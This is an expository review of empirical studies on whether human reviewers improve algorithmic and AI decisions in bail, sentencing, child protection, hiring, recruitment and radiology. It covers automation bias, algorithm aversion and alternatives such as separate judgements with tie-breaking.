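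Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 12 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom eight miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and simulate jailing the 20 that the algorithm rates as riskiest, which also leaves 70 people free. They know whether each of those 70 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. If the 20 include seven of the 12 who missed court, five of the remaining 70 missed court, compared with eight of the strict judge's 70.

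In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the New York data they used, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Those figures are for the best case. When the algorithm would release people whom even lenient judges jailed, researchers still have to assume how those people would have behaved. The simulation also replaced the judges' choices with the algorithm's, so it can't show how judges would decide if they received the algorithm's advice and could ignore it.

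### Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia gave its judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

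The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Yet the state had explicitly told judges that the scores were supposed to lower prison populations, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Judges could follow the scores and still send as many people to prison, because the longer sentences offset the shorter ones.

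Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to get high risk scores. A judge might agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that someone so young deserves less punishment. Sentences then match the risk of reoffending less closely, but this isn't necessarily a mistake, since sentencing has other purposes.

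Stevenson and Doleac also measured fairness. The Washington Informer reports that they concluded the scores disadvantaged young people and failed to reduce racial disparities. Judges apparently reduced the disadvantage to young people but didn't eliminate it. Even in the best circumstances, risk predictions explain only a tiny part of the variation in who reoffends, so judges might not have achieved much even if they had always followed the scores.

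Kentucky shows that the form of the advice matters. Judges there already knew whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. The legislature then recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

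In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), the economist Alex Albright compared defendants who scored 13, just below the line between moderate and high risk, with those who scored 14, just above it. Their risks were nearly the same, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation for leniency. Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases, while McKay gives the increase as 50%. Albright attributes this to judges being able to share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant caused trouble. The study measured how judges' decisions changed, but not whether they became more accurate or fairer. It suggests that some judges had ignored the earlier scores because they feared blame, a problem that a more accurate score wouldn't fix.

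### The judges who overrode the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it.

A judge who releases half of all defendants will see less misconduct than an algorithm that releases 80%, even if the judge is no better at predicting it. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge's overrides are better than the algorithm's choices, the people the judge releases should commit less misconduct than those the algorithm would release.

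Angelova and colleagues still had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, and they also used differences between judges for this. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending the trend suggests a rate of about 12% if judges released everyone in that group. This is less reliable than observing the outcomes, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of extending the trend.

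On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. (This doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were wrong. A judge can do worse than the algorithm overall while getting many individual overrides right.)

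The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, so a court could not tell the two groups apart by override rates alone. Both groups overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics, demographics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

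The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting money bail. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who looked low-risk, which didn't detectably reduce misconduct.

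These results support the view that people see too many exceptions to an algorithm's predictions, but that some of those exceptions are real. Removing the power to override for all judges would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also remove the contribution of the best judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest training the others to focus on the information that the best judges use, although they didn't test whether that works.

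### The trial in Dane County

The clearest test of whether a score helps is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula then turns these predictions into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signed promise or require cash bail.

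The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA, but they calculated its recommendation in all of them.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it, but required cash bail in almost the same share of cases. As in Virginia, the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

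Random assignment also deals with selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 800 in each would stay out of trouble if released without bail, though nobody can observe that number. If the judge releases 640 of them with the PSA and 620 without it, then 20 fewer people faced an unnecessary bail requirement with the PSA. The difference would be 20 whatever the hidden number was, as long as it was about the same in both groups.

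In the trial, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the judge's overall error rate, unnecessary bail, or releases followed by a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant effect among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

Testing the PSA alone was harder because the trial had no group in which it made the decisions. When the PSA recommended release and the judge required bail, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released without it. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results given these missing outcomes, like the range from two to 17 in the earlier example. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Its overall error rate for new crimes was significantly higher than the judge's only among non-white defendants, so letting it decide alone could have made the system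 less fair as well as harsher.

The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, giving it the same facts about each defendant. It too imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. A newer model might choose better, but it would still lack whatever the judge learned in the courtroom.

### Why the court studies disagree

Studies in Virginia and Dane County found no clear benefit from giving judges a score. Studies disagree more sharply about whether an algorithm would do better alone. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that it would, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that it would do better than most judges, but it did worse in Dane County.

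| Study | Comparison | Equally strict? | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Algorithm alone against judges | Yes, when estimating the effect on crime | Accuracy and fairness |
| Angelova and colleagues | Algorithm alone against judges who saw its advice | Yes | Accuracy and fairness |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | PSA alone against a judge with and without it | No | Accuracy, overall and by race and sex |

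Much of the conflict may come from differences in how strict the algorithms were. The first two studies tested whether an algorithm could choose better whom to jail if it jailed as many people as the judges did. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for over a third of defendants, while the judge required it for only a quarter. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still do badly because officials have set the threshold for bail too low.

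This matters most for rare outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports that the PSA alone had a significantly higher overall error rate than the judge for violent crime, which followed about 5% of arrests. Suppose five in 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released. A tool that requires bail for 36 of them must be wrong about at least 31, even if it catches all five. A judge who requires bail for 25 can be wrong about at most 30, even if the judge catches none, and so would still have the lower error rate. The result is good evidence that the PSA's recommendations were too harsh for someone who counts unnecessary bail and missed violent crimes equally, but weak evidence about whether the judge or the PSA was better at identifying dangerous defendants.

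Few people would count those mistakes equally. In the 2024 version, for violent crime, the judge is clearly preferable to the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent crime, which means that the release can be at most about three times as bad as the bail. In the 2025 version, for new crimes of any kind, the judge is clearly preferable only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If crime is given more weight than that, the trial doesn't show which is better. The PSA alone wasn't clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

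The tools differed too. Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on a large set of past cases, while the PSA combines a few facts with a fixed formula. The PSA could therefore fail without giving much reason to doubt better tools, and success in a simulation is weak evidence for the tools that courts actually use.

The judges and their goals also differed across the studies. The papers on Dane County describe the same judge deciding with and without the PSA. If that judge resembled the best 10% in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, we would expect the tool to do worse. The law in that city also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so scoring them on that risk alone is reasonable, whereas Virginia's judges could legitimately consider blame and mercy as well.

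The Dane County results are also provisional because they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. They might miss changes in how the judge used the tool, too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that seeing advice in some cases may change how a person thinks about the others. If the judge learned from the PSA which facts to look for, the decisions made without it would improve too, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's benefit. An earlier test found no sign of this in Dane County but may have been too weak to detect it. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

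### Child protection

Child protection agencies face a harder version of the bail problem. Staff who receive a report of abuse or neglect must decide whether to investigate. Without an investigation, they may never learn that a child was in danger, but investigating may itself change what happens to the child.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a risk score that a computer calculates from county records. A technical fault once made some of these scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

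Green acknowledged this exception when he argued against human oversight. It is evidence that reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones, since staff who just distrusted the tool would have rejected right and wrong scores equally often. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they had some basis for noticing that a score didn't fit the case.

But the study measured whether staff resisted miscalculated scores, which is a narrow kind of accuracy. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and staff may see no sign of that error. The comparison doesn't show whether children were safer or decisions were fairer.

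Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills came closer to measuring safety in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial that gave child protection workers access to an algorithm's risk score for some reports and not for others. When workers had access to the score, children made fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial disparities in families' contact with the agency narrowed.

A strength of this trial is its outcome measure, because hospitals can record a child's injury whether or not the agency investigated the family. Hospital records still miss neglect and untreated injuries. The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it supports assisted decisions but doesn't show whether the workers improved on the algorithm alone.

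Hotline staff may benefit more than bail judges because they have more to read. A family can have years of records across several agencies, and a score can draw attention to a pattern that a worker would miss in a short meeting. A judge can quickly read most of what goes into the PSA.

### Managers who hired against the test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that gave job applicants a test and let managers overrule the results. The managers were hiring for low-skilled service jobs with high turnover, and the researchers judged their choices by how long the new employees stayed.

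Managers who often overrode the hiring test ended up with worse hires overall, as Angelova and colleagues summarise the finding. Overrides based on useful knowledge about applicants should have led to better hires, so this suggests that many of these managers were following mistaken hunches or personal preferences.

The study measured one kind of accuracy, how long hires stayed, and didn't focus on fairness. That is a reasonable measure for a job with high turnover, but it could miss other qualities. A manager might knowingly choose an excellent worker who will leave after a year over a mediocre one who will stay for three. The result also describes managers' overall patterns, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake.

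### Recruiters and an AI that favoured men

Recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, allows a rare comparison of recruiters alone, AI alone and the two together. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a job. Since 2023, an AI has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can look through before searching or ignore.

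Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men.

| How Jobindex chose candidates | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates | 0.699 |
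| Recruiter who ignored the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who looked at the list and then searched | 0.854 |

If recruiters contacted 100 of every 1,000 men, they would contact about 70, 81 and 85 of every 1,000 women at these ratios. The AI had learned from recruiters' past choices, including some made when they could see candidates' names and photos, so it may have copied their bias toward men.

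Recruiters corrected part of the AI's imbalance when they chose from its list, raising the ratio to 0.791. The candidates they then found in their own searches had a ratio of 0.876, higher than the ratio when recruiters ignored the AI altogether. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that looking at the AI's list helped recruiters search more fairly.

That explanation is possible, but recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's top candidates were slightly more balanced in the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.710) than across all jobs (0.699), so the two sets of jobs apparently differed before any recruiter made a choice. This could account for part of the fairly small gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The gap between the AI and the recruiters is larger and harder to explain this way.

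The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, whether or not they suited the job. Women could receive fewer contacts partly because Jobindex had more vacancies in male-dominated fields, but this can't be the whole explanation. In childcare, where women had 63.7% of the CVs, they were still only 0.73 times as likely as men to be contacted. Among executives and board members, where men had about three quarters of the CVs, women were 1.39 times as likely as men to be contacted.

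The study measured fairness and provides little evidence about accuracy, because Jobindex has no data on which candidates got the jobs. It does record how many candidates replied positively, and recruiters with more balanced lists did no worse on that measure. This is only weak evidence that fairness doesn't require worse candidates, since many people reply positively to jobs they won't get.

### When a reviewer adds discrimination

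Regulators often test an algorithm for bias and then require a person to make the final decision. Talia Gillis argues in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that they are testing the wrong thing, because the person can remove the algorithm's bias or add their own, and applicants are affected by the decision the two produce together.

In her formal model with Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, hiding gender or race from an algorithm can make the final decisions less equal if the person using it is biased. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that women with a given work history perform ten points worse than men. An algorithm that ignores gender gives a man and a woman with that history the same score of 70, and the manager lowers hers to 60. If the algorithm took gender into account and still predicted 70 for the woman, the manager would have less reason to subtract anything.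 This depends on the manager trusting the prediction, and the model doesn't show how often real managers behave this way.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their own biases also influenced the decisions.

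The experiment measured fairness, not whether participants chose the best worker or the safest borrower. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a loan officer might be more careful with a real applicant. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, so the result raises doubts about laws that rely on a reviewer to catch discrimination.

The reviewers struggled to spot discrimination because it is a pattern across many cases, and a reviewer usually sees one case at a time. If a lender's AI rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, each rejection may look reasonable on its own. A loan officer reviewing one application might never notice the gap, which an auditor could find in an afternoon by comparing 1,000 decisions. Jobindex's recruiters were better placed because they could look beyond the AI's suggestions and add other candidates, and their lists were most balanced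 when they did.

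## Does a human reviewer make an AI more accurate?

Most trials of AI in clinics and courts have no group in which the AI decides alone, so they can't show whether the person improves on the AI.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

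The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On that test, AI would raise a person's score by about 6 points, but the combination would still score about 2 points below the better of the two. The JAMA article relies mainly on this meta-analysis.

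Results varied very widely around the average. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the two together performed slightly better (0.19), though that could be chance. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, which is too few to show whether this works better.

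Many participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, and some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. Most scores weighted all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be worth keeping people involved even when they lower average accuracy, if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

The AI in these experiments is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of a person and an AI again beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although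 these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### Who was better to begin with

In the 2024 meta-analysis, a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

One study in the meta-analysis shows both patterns. The researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for three tasks, including these two.

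| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI advice raised people's accuracy on a hotel review task by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained 18 by copying the AI every time. On a bird task, advice from an AI that was less accurate than they were still raised their accuracy by 9 points.

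Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from how they measured synergy. When the person is better alone, augmentation and synergy both mean that the combination beats the person. AI advice usually improves people's decisions, so we would expect synergy to be common in these cases even if good performers had no special talent for handling advice. When the AI is better alone, synergy requires the combination to beat the AI, which is harder than beating the person.

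If Green is right that agencies usually buy algorithms that predict better than their staff, most legally required review falls in the less favourable group.

### Different errors, and a way to tell who is right

Suppose a person and a machine each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and each gets 80 right. The gain from combining their answers depends on whether they make the same mistakes and how well they settle disagreements.

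| Errors they share | Cases where they disagree | Right answers if they settle disagreements by tossing a coin | Right answers if they settle three quarters of disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 85 |
| All 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A human reviewer can make an AI more accurate only if the reviewer has different information or makes different errors, and has some ability to tell who is right in a particular case. If the reviewer and the AI make all the same errors, they never disagree, so nothing alerts them to a mistake. If they never make an error on the same case, at least one of them is always right, but this helps only if they can tell which one.

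The second requirement is stricter when the machine is more accurate than the person. Suppose that out of 100 cases the machine gets 90 right, the person gets 80 right, and they never err on the same case. They disagree in 30 cases, and the machine is right in 20 of these. A person who settles 60% of the disagreements correctly does better than chance, but the total is 88 correct, two fewer than the machine alone. To beat the machine, the person must settle more than two thirds correctly. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that more than half of their overrides must be right.

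Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. They assume that nobody changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The combination is then more accurate than either alone only if its final decisions are right more than half the time both when they side with the person against the AI and when they side with the AI against the person.

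They applied this to seven sets of medical data in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone in only three. In the other four, the AI did better than the clinicians alone, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

In one of those four, radiologists assessed MRI scans of knees. Either the radiologist or the AI was right in about 95% of the readings, so a radiologist who always chose correctly between the two answers would have been about 95% accurate. They disagreed in 507 readings. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of these and were right in 202. They switched to the AI's answer in the other 67 and were right in 46. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% before they saw the AI's answers and 80% for the AI alone.

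Campagner and colleagues describe these four cases as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own figures suggest that the clinicians would have done better by deferring to the AI more often. In all four, clinicians rejected correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the knee study, they rejected correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 21 times.

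### Why radiologists misused good predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts combine an AI's prediction with what they know. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

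The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see the AI's predictions, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to them. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The radiologists therefore had something to add. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the radiologists and the AI would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher risk estimate than one without it.

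Radiologists did not combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment ideally, because they gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as separate evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, puts it at 25%. If anything, this should make the radiologist slightly less worried. But 25% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more worried. Giving it full weight would triple the odds and raise the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 56%. Giving it a quarter of that weight, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues estimate, would raise it to about 36%, a small move in the wrong direction.

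In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a condition with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should use the AI's prediction to send each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Radiologists should rarely see the prediction. If they combined it correctly with their own judgment, it would make sense for many more of them to have the AI's help.

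The AI in this experiment was a 2019 model that was given only the X-ray. A newer model that was also given the clinical history would probably be more accurate, but the radiologists would then have less to add. The right division of cases could therefore change with each new system.

### Adjusting a prediction without new facts

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested people who, unlike the radiologists, had no information that the AI lacked. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each student, they saw a short profile with facts such as favourite subject and family background. They could get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average.

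Some participants had to accept the prediction they received. For the others, the prediction was already filled in and they could adjust it or submit it unchanged, so they were acting as reviewers.

Participants chose the model over the other person 66% of the time when they had to accept its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for participants who could adjust and 17.4 for those who couldn't.

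The participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

This was difficult for the participants because the model made its largest errors on students whose results didn't fit their profiles, and the participants had only those profiles to go on. They had no extra information comparable to the broken leg. The experiment is good evidence that review does little for accuracy when the reviewer has no information the machine lacks, but it is weaker evidence about a caseworker who can phone the claimant.

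Higher uptake could make up for the lost accuracy if people would otherwise ignore a good model and decide alone. Suppose 66% of staff would use a model they can't adjust and 73% would use one they can, with the same average errors as in the experiment. Allowing adjustments would then reduce the overall error only if staff who decided alone were off by more than about 24 percentiles. The experiment didn't offer participants the choice of deciding alone, so the real effect on uptake could be different. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the two researchers' Oxford Law Blogs summary of their work, says the right balance depends on how reliable the system is and how much the reviewer knows.

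### Keeping the two judgements separate

If people use an AI's advice badly, an organisation could collect their judgement without showing them the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

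The researchers simulated this using ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of about 4.5.

It did better mainly because people were reluctant to change their minds.

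| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person who received AI advice | Second person breaking the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time | Agreed with the AI 71% of the time |
| AI was wrong | Kept their own right answer 80% of the time | Rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time |

Tie-breakers were worse at stopping the AI's errors. But the AI was right 77% of the time, so tie-breaking gained more from accepting its correct answers than it lost from accepting its wrong ones. An organisation that cares most about catching the AI's rare errors might prefer the usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's advice.

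For yes-or-no decisions, the method gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, so the people overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. Suppose each person is right 75% of the time and all errors, including the AI's, are independent. When the two people agree, they are right 90% of the time, so letting them overrule the AI improves accuracy only if the AI alone is right less than 90% of the time. The method would be right about 86% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only about 92% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time.

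Weak human judgement makes this worse. In one of the ten datasets, people could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, the method would be right about 69% of the time. That might still be more accurate than giving people advice they mostly ignore, but it would be much less accurate than the AI alone.

The comparison with AI advice also isn't quite even. The new method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people who received advice worked alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of human time. The simulation also used answers from people who thought they were deciding alone. A first reader who knows that someone else may break a tie might take less care.

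### Learning when to trust the AI

People in these experiments may use AI badly partly because they have little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants in a typical study judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any part of the study.

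Human-AI combinations did somewhat better in studies with feedback (an average *g* of 0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone) than in studies without it (−0.17), though the evidence for a difference was weak. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

This could be why the original meta-analysis found, surprisingly, that explanations made no clear difference. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, but someone who later finds out which answers were right can learn which explanations to distrust.

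But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The studies that gave feedback may have used tasks on which people and AI already worked well together. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

If feedback does matter, many real reviewers will find it hard to learn, because they hear about their mistakes late or never. A bail judge who jails someone, for example, doesn't find out whether that was a mistake. But real reviewers handle thousands of cases, rather than the 30 in a short experiment, so even patchy feedback might eventually teach them something that participants couldn't learn.

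### Testing all four arrangements on the same cases

A hospital or agency can't tell from these averages whether its own reviewers improve its own AI's decisions. A trial that compared unaided, assisted, reviewed and automated decisions on the same cases could answer that question.

In breast screening, for example, researchers could use past mammograms from women whose later health they know. They would randomly assign radiologists to read the scans without AI, to read them with AI advice, or to review the AI's finished answer and either approve or reverse it. The AI would also decide every case alone. No radiologist would see the same scan twice.

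| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Assisted against unaided | Does the AI improve on the radiologist? |
| Reviewed against automated | Does the reviewer improve on the AI? |
| Assisted against reviewed | Does it matter whether radiologists form their own answer or just approve one? |
| Automated against unaided | Which is better alone? |

The researchers would count missed cancers and false alarms separately, and also count the errors that reviewers corrected and the correct answers that they made wrong. They could add a fifth group to test the tie-break method, and give feedback to half of each group. The trial would need roughly 3,200 decisions in each arrangement to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 92%, and many more to measure rare errors such as missed cancers.

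Radiologists may behave differently when they know that no patient depends on their answer, so the hospital would also need to check the result in ordinary use. It could record the AI's answers while radiologists treated patients as usual, without letting the AI decide anything. The records would still have a selective labels problem, because doctors may never find a slow-growing cancer in a woman they didn't recall.

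That problem is a much bigger obstacle in bail and hiring. When a judge and an algorithm disagree, researchers could choose at random which one decides, but that would mean jailing some people by chance. Without such a trial, researchers have only estimates and ranges like those from Dane County.

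## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

*Automation bias* makes reviewers less likely to correct a wrong output (a lower *c* in the earlier notation), and *algorithm aversion* makes them more likely to change a right one (a higher *f*). Experiments have found both, and have measured fairly well how much wrong advice sways people. There is much less evidence on time pressure and on whether people lose skill by relying on a machine.

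### Automation bias

One of the clearest measurements of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

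| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "AI" alone had an accuracy of 70%, since 28 of those 40 suggestions were right. The figures in the table imply that the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right, barely better than the "AI" alone, while the inexperienced ones did worse than it, at about 62%.

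The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without any suggestion, so they may have made some of the errors anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than suggestions from systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

A smaller study that Sánchez describes does compare the same people with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the missing mark as a sign that the scan was clear. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

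Experience helps, but studies disagree about how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only seven with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The sample was small, and in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 mammogram readers in which detection software made the six most skilled readers worse at finding difficult cancers.

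Training may not be enough to make reviewers catch the machine's errors. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases, and the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the errors' effect. But the result is a reason to doubt that the AI Act's rule on awareness of automation bias will achieve much by itself.

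### Anchoring on the first answer

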